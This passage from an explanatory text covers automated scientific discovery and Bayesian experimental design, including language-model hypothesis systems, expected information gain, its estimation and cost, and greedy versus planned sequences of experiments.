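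The comparison between rows is rough, since the methods had different computing budgets and Yao and colleagues used a stricter rule for counting a formula as correct. Their experiments within their own method are more convincing. Adding a language model's suggestions to the fixed list left the share of correct formulas about the same, at 18.8%. When they cut the list down to powers and simple products, their method found only 1.6% of the formulas, and the language model's suggestions raised that to 10.1%. Although each invented law was new as a whole, many could be built from ordinary parts such as exponentials and square roots. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a language model contributed scientific knowledge.

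### Measuring where the candidates disagree

All these tests give the program a fixed set of data. *LLM-AutoSciLab*, the system that lets a language model write the hypotheses, also chooses its own measurements. A small language model produces many candidate mechanisms, and the program groups them into families. A larger model then writes a leading hypothesis, some rivals, and the regions where an experiment could distinguish them. While confidence in the leading formula is low, the program measures where the candidates' predictions differ most, just as the chemist would go to a concentration of 20. Confidence depends partly on whether the program keeps getting the same formula when it refits random resamples of the data. Once confidence is high enough, the program chooses measurements that help it estimate the formula's constants more precisely.

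The main test was NewtonBench, a collection of physical laws deliberately altered so that a memorised law gives the wrong answer. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes it as covering 12 areas of physics, with 27 versions each. *LLM-AutoSciLab* reports that its system found the correct formula in 67.6% of tasks, compared with 24.1% for PySR on fixed data and 6.5% for a language model working alone. PySR's formulas were numerically accurate in 74.5% of tasks, so in about half of all tasks it found a wrong formula that still fit. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rule about disagreement.

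The results on simulated enzymes were closer. Each task offered seven controls, such as temperature, acidity and the concentration of an inhibitor, some of which had no effect. *LLM-AutoSciLab* found the correct rate law in 35.1% of tasks, and a Bayesian design method with a fixed set of candidate mechanisms found it in 31.6%. The Bayesian method did better on the easy tasks, where the correct mechanism was a textbook one, finding the law in 78% of them compared with 56% for *LLM-AutoSciLab*. On the hard tasks it never found the law, while *LLM-AutoSciLab* did in 43%. A language model seems to help most when the right formula is missing from the list of candidates, as the carbon film was.

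Every experiment in the study was simulated, and the NewtonBench measurements had no noise. When the researchers added noise, prediction error rose smoothly, but the share of correct formulas fell in abrupt steps as rival laws became impossible to tell apart. *LLM-AutoSciLab* also claims that the system needs two to five times fewer experiments than its best competitors, but this is shaky because the paper gives the baseline for the enzyme tasks as 20 experiments in one passage and 60 in another.

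Murphy reran the enzyme tasks with his own program, which weights each formula by the Bayesian information criterion. It starts with three measurements and takes 22 more where the weighted formulas disagree most. Its predictions were clearly better than those of *LLM-AutoSciLab* for the same number of experiments. But it had an advantage, since its first list of candidates included the nine textbook mechanisms on which the benchmark is based. The comparison also leaves out the 56 of 171 runs in which *LLM-AutoSciLab* didn't produce a usable formula at every stage.

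### Reading a formula and understanding it

Murphy prints some of the laws the two programs had found after 15 experiments. In one task, the true rate levels off as the main ingredient increases, falls when an inhibitor is present, and rises exponentially with temperature. *LLM-AutoSciLab* returned a product of powers, readable with school algebra, in which the temperature has an exponent of 25.804 and the leading constant is 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹.

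A reader can also find faults in the formula without running an experiment. It predicts a rate that grows without limit as the main ingredient increases, which is impossible for an enzyme. It also multiplies everything else by a power of the inhibitor's concentration, so it breaks down when there is no inhibitor. Readers can similarly check whether the units match, whether each effect has the right sign, and whether a known special case comes out correctly. A neural network that predicted the rates equally well would offer much less to inspect.

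The exponent of 25.804 is harder to judge. Around 310 kelvin, roughly body temperature, it makes the rate rise with temperature as steeply as an exponential law with a constant of about 8,000 kelvin. Ten degrees higher, the two still agree to about 1%. The exponential law's constant measures the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react, but the exponent has no such physical meaning. A chemist who knew the exponential law might recognise that the equation approximates it, but the exponent would just look strange to other readers.

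A formula also doesn't show where it stops being true. The measurements behind 1.95 × C end at a concentration of 5, but a reader who has only the formula can put in 500. Readers need the range of the measurements too, and ideally the other formulas that fitted about as well.

Invented variables are easier to miss. In another of Murphy's tests, the program learned to predict blood sugar in simulated diabetic patients after meals and insulin doses. It was given only glucose readings and insulin, while the simulator tracked 13 hidden quantities. One of the learned models had six, including two added ones that Murphy labels insulin memory and sensor lag. Readable labels and good predictions don't show that the simulated patient contains anything like them. Murphy scores predictions rather than recovery of the true mechanism because different hidden mechanisms can predict similar results. *DiscoverPhysics*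 (2026), which has language models infer the force laws of invented worlds, scores more than prediction, on the grounds that accuracy alone doesn't capture what makes a theory valuable.

For philosophers, understanding takes more than being able to read the symbols. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) use a criterion from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. The chemist can see at a glance that C / (0.480 + 0.0078 × C) flattens out, because the 0.480 hardly matters once C is large. Nobody could see at a glance how the polynomial with five constants behaves. Krenn and Champion also imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions. A predictor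 that returned only probabilities would leave them in the same position.

Whether a theory meets the criterion depends on the reader as well as the theory, and simple notation doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. The physicist Krenn and his colleagues worked on software that designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing plans. The team could calculate what each design would do, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why the designs worked. An earlier program of his, Theseus, gave results that were easier to understand because it drew quantum-optics experiments as simple graphs and removed everything unnecessary. The researchers could then identify the principle behind one solution and apply it to other problems.

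Krenn and Champion want a "Teacher AI" that explains machine discoveries, answers questions and sets exercises, and they know of no practical attempt to build one. They have turned de Regt and Dieks's criterion into a test of whether a machine can teach what it has found, though they admit the test doesn't scale. A good enough teacher could probably get a chemist to understand 1.95 × C perfectly, including why the rate should double when the reactant's concentration doubles, but the rate might still level off at a concentration of 20.

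## Scoring an experiment by how much it would teach

A run at a concentration of 20 would distinguish the chemist's two formulas better than a dozen runs at 3, as a plot of the curves makes clear. Most laboratory choices are less obvious, because one test may be quick and vague and another slow and decisive. Expected information gain (EIG), the average number of bits of uncertainty that an experiment is predicted to remove, puts such tests on one scale.

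Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Claude Shannon's work on uncertainty. He applied it to experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision.

### Two ways to compute the gain

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, so there is 1 bit to learn, and three tests are available.

| Test | Chance of a positive result under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 | EIG |
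|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.119 bits |

One way to compute the EIG is to ask how much uncertainty about the hypotheses would remain:

EIG = entropy of the hypotheses − average entropy of the hypotheses after the result

Whichever result test A gives, one hypothesis then has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. That leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

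The other way starts from the result. This quantity is called the mutual information between hypothesis and result:

EIG = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result once the hypothesis is known

Before test A, positive and negative results are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty, because the test makes errors. The difference is again 0.531 bits.

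The two calculations always agree, because the total uncertainty about a hypothesis and a result together doesn't depend on which of them a person learns first. For example, the chemist's run on purified feedstock has two possible results, one that gains 0.189 bits with probability 0.6 and one that gains 0.456 bits with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.296 bits. The other calculation starts with the entropy of the result, 0.971 bits, and subtracts its average entropy for somebody who knows the cause, 0.675 bits, which also gives 0.296.

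Each of the three tests in the table is equally likely to come out positive or negative, so a selector that scored tests by how unpredictable their results are would rate them the same. But the uncertainty in test B comes entirely from noise, so the chemist learns nothing from its result.

The EIG also improves on the ordering program's rule of picking the test with the widest gap between its two probabilities. At even odds, a test with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 has a gap of 0.2 and an EIG of 0.030 bits. A test with probabilities of 0 and 0.15 has a narrower gap but an EIG of 0.079 bits, because a positive result would rule out one hypothesis.

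The EIG is an average, so it can hide how much a single result would teach. The chemist currently gives the impurity a probability of 0.75 and clumping 0.25. With these probabilities, the microscope has an EIG of 0.41 bits and the cooler run 0.14. If the microscope shows enlarged particles, the two probabilities swap. The entropy is still 0.81 bits, so by that measure the chemist has learned nothing, even though they now think clumping is the more likely cause. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, which is 0.79 bits for this result. If the particles are not enlarged, the divergence is 0.25 bits and the entropy falls by 0.59. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the two measures have the same average, which here is 0.41 bits.

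### The price of a bit

Test C is less informative than test A but may be better value. If A costs $800 and C costs $100, A costs about $1,510 per bit and C about $840. C is the better buy as long as A costs at least 4.5 times as much. For the price of one A, the chemist could run C eight times and gain about 0.60 bits, provided that the errors are independent. That is slightly more than A provides but well below 8 × 0.119 = 0.95 bits, because the later runs partly repeat information from the earlier ones.

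Dividing by cost has a weakness, which *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) discusses for a similar rule. If all experiments cost the same, the cost cancels out, and the rule makes the same choice whether a run costs $1 or $1 million. It also never indicates that the remaining experiments aren't worth doing. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) subtracts the cost from the information instead, so a program can stop when another experiment would cost more than it is worth. Somebody then has to put a price on a bit:

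| Value of a bit | Test A, net | Test C, net | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | +$262 | +$137 | A |
| $1,000 | −$269 | +$19 | C |
| $500 | −$535 | −$41 | Stop |

Choosing by the ratio gives C in every row. Neither rule accounts for harm, so a test that vents a toxic gas has the same EIG as one that gives the same results safely.

A program can score an experiment only if it is fully specified, and language models often leave details out. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 simulated problems, each about why a machine-learning model with six components had improved. An experiment removes some of the components and repeats the training 2 to 12 times, so there are 693 possible designs. Each design uses 1 unit of the budget, plus 0.6 for each component removed and 0.35 for each repeat, and any design over the budget scores zero.

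When a language model named only a type of action and a fixed program filled in the details, the resulting experiments achieved 13% of the best affordable information per unit of cost. When the model had to state the components and the number of repeats, the figure rose to between 53% and 77%, depending on the model and its settings. Much of that difference comes from the fixed program's defaults, and a good technician might well have chosen the details better. In a separate test on 60 scenarios adapted from published papers, the rankings by information per unit of cost agreed fairly well with the judgments of 18 people with research experience, with an average correlation of 0.73. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the test doesn't show whether the rankings match what the experiments would have taught.

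### Estimating the gain

With two hypotheses and a yes-or-no result, four probabilities are enough to compute the EIG. But the constants in the chemist's formulas could take any value, and a measured rate could be any number. The EIG is also the average of log₂(p(y | h) / p(y)), where y is a result and h is the hypothesis behind it. For test A, that is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531. The overall probability of a result, p(y), is hard to compute because it is an average over every hypothesis, and a program must recompute it for every possible result.

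Nested Monte Carlo estimates it with two loops. In the outer loop, the program draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and simulates a result from it. In the inner loop, it draws several more hypotheses and averages the probabilities they give to that result to estimate p(y). It then takes the logarithm of the ratio and averages it over many passes of the outer loop.

With too few inner draws, the estimated score is too high on average. Test A should score 0.53 bits, but it averages 0.58 with ten inner draws, 0.90 with two, and 1.27 with one, even though there is only 1 bit to learn. This happens because the inner average is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and the logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an overestimate of the same size.

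More draws reduce the error only slowly, because the amount of computing grows with the number of outer draws times the number of inner draws. Rainforth and colleagues' convergence rate implies that reducing the typical error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. If each draw needs an hour-long simulation, even a rough estimate may take too long to compute.

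Using the same draws in both loops takes less computation. However, the hypothesis that produced a result then counts toward the estimate of the result's overall probability, p(y). That hypothesis usually gives the result a high probability, so the estimate of p(y) comes out too high and the EIG too low. With two draws in total, test A would score 0.27 bits on average. Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, keep the shared draws but leave out the one that produced the result. The EIG estimate is then too high. They consider this the better error because they found that the excess usually grows with the true EIG, which makes good experiments stand out more. In the example with two inner draws, the score is 0.37 bits too high for test A and 0.06 bits too high for test C.

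The ranking therefore usually stays the same, but a comparison of value for money may change. If A cost 4.7 times as much as C, C would be slightly better value, but A would look better on the two-draw estimates.

Dinkel and colleagues also save computation by spending more of it on the promising experiments. Their program starts with a few draws for each experiment on a fixed list, using the same draws for all of them so that chance affects them alike. It estimates the probability that each experiment is worse than the current best, drops those that probably are, and uses more draws on the rest until one remains. Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, group simulated results that would lead to similar posteriors and share the inner calculation within each group, because sharing it among all results works badly for the unusual ones.

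Another approach is to train a neural network once to approximate the difficult part, then reuse it. If the network approximates p(y), the estimated EIG is either exact or too high, apart from sampling noise. For example, if it assigns a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 to a positive result in test A, the estimate is 0.56 bits. If the network approximates the posterior instead, the estimate is either exact or too low. For example, if it assigns the favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.8 after test A, where Bayes' rule gives 0.9, the estimate is 0.48 bits. The true value therefore lies between 0.48 and 0.56 bits, which is enough to rank A above C.

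Software can also adjust the experiment and the posterior network at the same time to maximise the lower limit. This is much faster than estimating the gain of one candidate after another, but the search may pass over a very informative experiment if the network gives inaccurate posteriors for its results, because the lower limit for that experiment will be low.

### Limits with a proof

In one simple case there is an exact formula. Suppose the chemist is sure that the rate is proportional to the concentration, knows the slope to within a standard deviation of 0.1, and measures rates with an error of 0.2. If the uncertainty and the errors both follow bell curves, then:

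EIG = ½ × log₂(total variance of the result / variance of the measurement error)

At a concentration of 1, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and the gain is 0.16 bits. The gain rises to 1.43 bits at a concentration of 5 and 3.33 bits at 20. The best run uses the highest concentration the reactor allows, provided the rate is proportional to concentration.

For this kind of problem, maximising the EIG is closely related to a criterion from the 1950s called D-optimality. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) describes D-optimality as making the confidence region around the fitted constants as small as possible. Such classical criteria are hard to apply to curves, because the best experiment then depends on the true values of the constants, which the chemist is trying to find. To measure where a rate levels off, for example, the chemist would need to know roughly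 where to look. The EIG avoids this problem by averaging over all the values that are still plausible.

*Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) extends the simple formula to curved relationships. It replaces one of the formula's two variances with a quantity based on Fisher information, which is never larger than the variance and equals it only for a bell curve. Replacing the variance on top gives a lower limit on the EIG, and replacing the one underneath gives an upper limit. The two limits meet in the exact case above and move apart as the relationship becomes more curved. The experiment with the highest lower limit is provably close to the best, within a margin that depends on how curved the problem is.

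The proof covers continuous measurements with smooth distributions, so it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no test such as A. A laboratory would also have to estimate the variances and the Fisher information from simulations, and errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantee.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes a different approach and guarantees that the error of the estimate stays within a limit with high probability. Its method requires the experimenter to choose a probability distribution over experiments and draw one at random, instead of settling on a single design. All these guarantees apply only to the calculation, so if the model behind it is wrong, the EIG can be exact and still lead to the wrong choice of experiment.

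### Training a generator of experiments

Every method so far needs a list of experiments, or at least a few dials to turn. A laboratory that can combine hundreds of reagents, temperatures and durations has far too many options to list. The experiment generator in the Scientist AI proposal would write informative experiments directly. The recipe that Bengio and colleagues give for training it starts by building its own data:

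1. Draw a candidate experiment from the current version of the generator, with some extra randomness so that it explores.
2. Draw a theory that bears on the experiment from the Scientist AI's posterior.
3. Draw a result, using the Scientist AI's probabilities for that experiment if that theory is true.

The Scientist AI then estimates p(y | h) and p(y), and the logarithm of their ratio, p(y | h) / p(y), becomes a training target for a second network, the gain estimator. A single target can be far from the EIG. For test A, it is 0.85 bits when the result points to the true hypothesis and −2.32 bits when the result points away from it. But a network trained to minimise its squared error on many such targets will learn to predict roughly their average, which is the EIG. After training, it can score a new experiment in one step, with no inner loop.

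The estimator then trains the generator, which is a GFlowNet, the kind of network that earlier sampled hypotheses in proportion to their scores. It learns to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is higher. If the probability were proportional to the gain, it would propose test A 82% of the time, test C 18%, and test B never.

Sampling gives a group planning twenty runs more varied proposals than always picking the top score, and it prevents one experiment that the estimator has overrated from taking every slot. But proportional sampling works badly when there are many poor options. If the candidates were test A and 1,000 tests worth 0.01 bits each, the generator would propose test A only 5% of the time, because the weak tests' scores add up to 10 bits. Raising each gain to the fourth power before sampling would push that above 99%, but it would also bring back some of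 the risk of trusting one overrated score. The recipe requires only that the probability increase with the gain, so whoever builds the system chooses the exponent.

The estimator also inherits the Scientist AI's mistakes. The theories, the results and both probabilities all come from the Scientist AI, so the estimator learns how much an experiment would teach if those probabilities were right. Bengio and colleagues propose this recipe but report no test of it. The recipe doesn't account for cost, though a builder could presumably divide each experiment's gain by its price before training the generator.

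### Parameters, predictions and the best material

To score an experiment by how much it would teach, we have to specify what it should teach about. Suppose a company is considering three new catalysts and has a rough prediction of each one's activity. Each measurement has an error of 2. The activities are unrelated, so testing one catalyst gives no information about the others. Its current best catalyst has an activity of 80. The company has already ordered catalyst 2 for a small plant, where the manager needs a forecast.

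| Catalyst | Predicted activity | Gain about the catalyst tested | Gain about catalyst 2 | Expected improvement on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ± 10 | 2.35 bits | 0 bits | under 0.001 |
| 2 | 70 ± 6 | 1.66 bits | 1.66 bits | 0.12 |
| 3 | 78 ± 3 | 0.85 bits | 0 bits | 0.45 |

A scientist who wants to learn the model's unknown quantities, or parameters, would test catalyst 1, since its activity is the most uncertain. The plant manager would test catalyst 2. Someone looking for a better catalyst would test catalyst 3 and consider a precise measurement of catalyst 1 a waste of money.

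The manager wants to make predictions. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares Lindley's measure with a similar one for predictions. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) uses a recent version called expected predictive information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about results at chosen target points. An experiment can't be expected to give more information about a prediction than about the parameters the prediction depends on. In the example, testing catalyst 2 would give 1.66 bits of information about its true activity but only 1.20 bits about its next measurement, because that measurement will have its own error.

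In active learning, a machine learning program chooses the examples it learns from. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the main aim of active learning as improving the model. The program usually scores an example by how much information it would give about the model's parameters. Rainforth and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that this is a mistake, since people generally care about the predictions. In a large model, many parameters may hardly affect the answers to the questions anyone will ask.

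*A Bayesian active learning platform for scalable combination drug screens*, by Tosh, Tec and colleagues, describes BATCHIE, an active learning system for testing drugs in combination. With 200 drugs there are 19,900 pairs, before counting different doses. BATCHIE designs each batch of tests to be as informative as possible, given the results so far. Its purpose is to learn how cells respond across the whole range of combinations, not just to find the strongest one.

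Bayesian optimisation looks for the best material instead. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test. A classic score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero. Catalyst 3 has only a 25% chance of beating 80, but that chance is enough to give it a positive score. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) divides this score by the cost, so a designer tries small adjustments before rebuilding a prototype from scratch.

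### Comparisons with random selection

One way to test a rule for choosing experiments is to compare it with choosing at random. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) defines two measures for this. The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments, and the acceleration factor compares how many experiments each method needs to reach the same target. In a materials search, *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports that random sampling needed three to six times as many experiments as active learning to reach the same results, depending on how the scientist organised the search.

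Other gains are much smaller. *From orbital analysis to active learning* (2025) trained a model to predict an energy gap in light-emitting molecules. With its best rule for choosing which molecules to test, the average error was 0.069 electronvolts, compared with 0.072 for random selection. The error for random selection varied by 0.005, so the difference could easily be chance. Rules that spread the tests across different kinds of molecule did better than random selection, while a rule that favored promising candidates did clearly worse, as one might expect when the aim is an accurate model.

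*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes a laboratory robot that worked out which yeast genes make which enzymes. It took strains that each lacked one gene, added nutrients to the growth medium and checked whether the yeast grew. Using its rule for selecting experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The rule was also competitive with human performance.

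The factor of 100 reflects prices more than information. The two ratios imply that always choosing the cheapest experiment was already about 33 times cheaper than choosing at random, so the factor of 3 is a better guide to the value of picking informative tests. The robot was also rediscovering known facts about part of a well-studied pathway. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the task used 8 of the pathway's 16 genes and 9 of its 22 chemicals. A later simulation, *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, used synthetic data from a much larger metabolic model and reached the correct answer for about 10% of what random selection cost.

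Suppose one of eight genes is missing, each is equally likely to be the one, and a growth test gives a reliable answer. A test that shows which half of the genes contains the missing one gives 1 bit of information. A test of a single gene gives only 0.54 bits on average, because it will probably just rule out that gene and leave seven. The even split gives more information for the money unless it costs more than 1.84 times as much.

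*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that the robot scored an experiment by its price plus the expected price of the experiments still needed after each possible result, not by bits per dollar. Under this rule, a cheap test that leaves expensive work for later can rank below a more expensive one.

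## Planning several experiments ahead

The yeast robot's score included the expected price of later tests, but many programs that design experiments evaluate only the next one. Greedy design chooses each experiment for the information expected from that experiment alone, updates the probabilities with the result, and chooses again. Long-horizon design chooses each experiment for the information expected from the whole remaining sequence.

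Rainforth and colleagues note that greedy design usually beats a plan fixed in advance, because each choice can use the results so far. The information expected from a sequence of experiments is the sum of the gains expected at each step, so taking the largest gain every time would give the largest total if no experiment affected how informative later ones were. But most experiments make later ones less useful, and a few make them more useful.

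### When greedy choice is nearly as good

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that greedy choice comes close to the best plan under two conditions. The first is that no test is expected to reduce the value already gained. The second, called adaptive submodularity, is that a test's expected benefit never grows, whatever other results come in. This is a formal version of diminishing returns.

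Suppose the laboratory can run five tests, and consider the gap between what the chemist has now and what the best five-test plan would achieve. Because waiting never makes a test more useful, at least one available test must close at least a fifth of that gap now, and greedy choice picks a test at least that good. Each later greedy test closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap. After five tests, at most 0.8⁵ = 0.33 of the gap is left, so greedy choice has achieved at least 67% of the best plan's value. With more tests, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never goes below it.

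The yeast problem satisfies the condition if the growth tests are reliable and the chemist measures progress by the probability of the hypotheses ruled out. With eight equally likely genes, the first even split rules out half the probability, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Even splits again beat tests of a single gene, so greedy choice selects them and finds the gene in three tests, the fewest possible.

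The best three-test plan rules out 7/8 of the probability, but a plan that only just meets the guarantee rules out 63% of that, which leaves between three and four of the eight genes as suspects. The guarantee for settling a question with as few tests as possible is different, and it weakens as the problem gets bigger. Without adaptive submodularity, there may be no useful guarantee. Golovin and Krause show that for some problems, under standard assumptions about computing, no fast program can reliably find a plan anywhere near as good as the best one.

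### Two hidden switches

The condition fails in a small example. A box hides two switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and a researcher wants to know whether they are in the same position. The researcher can read either switch exactly, or use a test that compares them directly but gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. All three tests cost the same.

Suppose the researcher reads one switch and finds it up. The other is still equally likely to be up or down, so the chance that they agree is still 0.5, and the reading has given 0 bits of information about whether they agree. Reading the other switch then answers the question.

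| Plan | Total after one test | Total after two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read one switch, then the other | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Use the noisy test twice | 0.119 bits | 0.219 bits |

A greedy program compares 0 for reading one switch with 0.119 for the noisy test, and chooses the test. It makes the same choice at every later step, because reading a single switch never changes the probability of agreement, however many noisy results have come in. To pass a probability of 0.95, the program needs four more results on one side than on the other, which takes about nine tests on average, while reading both switches would have given certainty in two steps.

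With two tests, greedy choice gets 22% of the best possible information. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply because reading the second switch is worth 0 bits on its own but 1 bit once the researcher has read the first. Laboratory calibrations and controls follow the same pattern. A blank run through an instrument gives no information about the sample, but the next measurement may be impossible to interpret without it.

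Sometimes the researcher can fix this without planning software. If "read both switches" is listed as one experiment, it yields 1 bit from two tests, or 0.5 bits per test, and a program that compares bits per test will choose it. The researcher could also ask the program to find the position of both switches instead of only whether they agree. Each reading is then worth 1 bit, and the noisy test is still worth 0.119. But if the box held ten switches and only two mattered, a program asked to find all ten positions might read the other eight first.

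### Simulating what comes next

When nobody has spotted the useful combinations beforehand, a program can look for them by simulating the future:

1. Pick a candidate for the next experiment.
2. Draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities, and simulate a result from it.
3. Update the probabilities as if the result were real, and choose a follow-up experiment.
4. Repeat for as many steps as the program looks ahead, and add up the gains.
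5. Average over many simulated futures, then do the same for the other candidates.

The program runs the candidate with the highest average total, records the real result and starts again. When it looks two steps ahead, it scores reading a switch at 0 + 1 = 1 bit and the noisy test at 0.119 + 0.100 = 0.219 bits, so it reads the switch.

The program has to look far enough ahead to reach the experiment that gives the information. If the box had three switches and the question were whether an odd number of them were up, the first two readings would both give 0 bits, so a program looking only two steps ahead would go back to the noisy test. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With 100 possible experiments and two possible results for each, there are 200 branches at every step, or 40,000 paths for two steps and 8 million for three. Programs therefore usually simulate only a sample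 of the paths or choose the follow-up experiments by a quick rule.

In less contrived problems the benefit can be small. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, had GPT-5 propose four questions at various points in games of Twenty Questions about animals, then simulated eight continuations of each. Early in the game, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over several questions only 20% to 40% of the time. A random choice would be best about 25% of the time, so immediate gain was a poor guide. But the four questions were nearly equally good, so the choice made little difference. Choosing by the two-question total left about 26 animals in play after two questions, compared with 28 when choosing by immediate gain.

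### Training a policy before the experiment

A program that simulates the future before each experiment repeats much of the same work every time. It can instead run the simulations before the first experiment and use them to train a neural network. The trained network is called a design policy, and it maps the results so far to the next experiment.

*Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) introduced a practical way to train a network to choose a sequence of experiments. The training program draws a hypothesis from the prior and treats it as true. The network chooses an experiment, the program simulates the result, and the network uses that result to choose the next experiment, until the sequence is complete. The program scores the whole sequence with the same formula as a single result, log₂(p(y | h) / p(y)), estimating p(y) from the true hypothesis and a set of rivals drawn from the prior. It then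 adjusts the network to raise the score and repeats the process many thousands of times. Because the score covers the full sequence, a reading that gives 0 bits by itself can still raise the score by making a later reading useful.

The number of rivals limits the score. With 1,023 rivals, no sequence of experiments can score more than log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, even if it would yield more information. Using more rivals raises the limit but makes training slower. It doesn't affect the speed of the finished policy.

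In one test, the task was to find two hidden sources, whose signals fade with the square of the distance, by choosing 30 places to measure one after another. The trained policy moved outwards in a spiral until it met a strong signal, then took several measurements close together. It gained at least 10.9 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with about 8.8 for a greedy method. The policy took 0.05 seconds to make all 30 choices, and the greedy method took about two and a half hours.

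Planning probably accounts for only part of the gain. The greedy method did no better than a fixed list of 30 places chosen before any measurement, even though only the greedy method could react to results. It had to approximate the posterior after every measurement, and errors in those approximations may have hurt its performance considerably. The policy avoids these errors because it never computes a posterior.

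Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, applied the method to simulated bioreactors, where the policy sets the feed rate every hour for 14 hours. In one, the aim was to find out whether too much feed inhibits growth. The policy learned to start with a pulse of feed that pushed the reactor into the range where inhibition would show, then timed the remaining feeding based on what happened. In the other, its estimates of the growth constants had errors about 30% smaller than those from the best fixed schedule. The study did not compare those errors with a greedy method's. On a simulated electric motor, where a program may have only milliseconds to decide, the policy took 0.024 milliseconds per step, compared with 7.4 milliseconds for a method that did its calculations during the experiment.

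In 10 of 5,000 simulated bioreactor runs, misleading early measurements caused the policy to stop the feed, and the reactor ran out of nutrients. The researchers attribute this to too little training. A laboratory would still want a rule outside the network that keeps the feed above some minimum.

### Updating the policy partway through

A policy trained in advance has to handle every sequence of results that might occur, but a laboratory will see only one. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) pauses the experiment partway, computes the posterior from the real results so far, and uses it as the prior for a short round of extra training on the remaining experiments. Leaving out the earlier experiments loses nothing, because the best plan from that point depends only on the results already in hand.

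The table shows the gains in nats. The figures are lower limits, and a dash means that there was no test.

| Task | Experiments | Fixed plan | Greedy | Trained policy | Policy updated partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.9 | – |
| One hidden source | 10 | 3.9 | – | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Money now or later | 20 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Comparing two baskets of goods | 10 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 13.9 |

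In the third task, the program asks a simulated person to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, to learn how quickly money loses value for that person as the wait gets longer. The policy in the original study gained 5.0 nats on this task, so its advantage over greedy choice depends somewhat on the training run. The update halfway through added much more than that.

In the last task, the simulated person rates how much better one basket of goods is than another. The trained policy did clearly worse than greedy choice here. The ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, which often leaves training stuck on a mediocre policy. The updated policy did better than greedy choice, but by less than the uncertainty in the greedy result.

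The best time to update the policy was just past the middle of the sequence of experiments, when there was enough data to learn from and enough experiments left to benefit. In the search for one source, about a minute of computing gave most of the improvement. Updating also reduces the training needed beforehand. A policy given a fifth of the original training and updated after the fourth experiment or later did at least as well as the fully trained one.

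Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, point out that a trained policy cannot use what researchers already know about a particular case. If the chemist learns that this feedstock is unusually dirty, somebody has to retrain the policy to use that information. Updating it during a live experiment requires a simulator and more training, which may be too slow when the next choice is due in seconds. Their own policy accepts a researcher's prior or data from earlier runs as an extra input, and a filter discards whatever disagrees with the results so far. On four simulated tasks, the policy learned faster in the early experiments when the extra information was good, and performed similarly to a policy without it when the information was bad.

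### Planning under a budget

Limits on money or movement are a common reason to plan ahead, because an expensive experiment now may rule out two useful ones later. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* combines training with lookahead to handle limits that may change from one experiment to the next. Before the experiments begin, the researchers train one network to approximate the posterior and another to suggest experiments. Once they begin, a program builds a small tree of possible experiments and simulated results, and adjusts all the experiments in the tree together so that none exceeds the limits. It runs only the first experiment in the tree, then builds a new tree from the real result.

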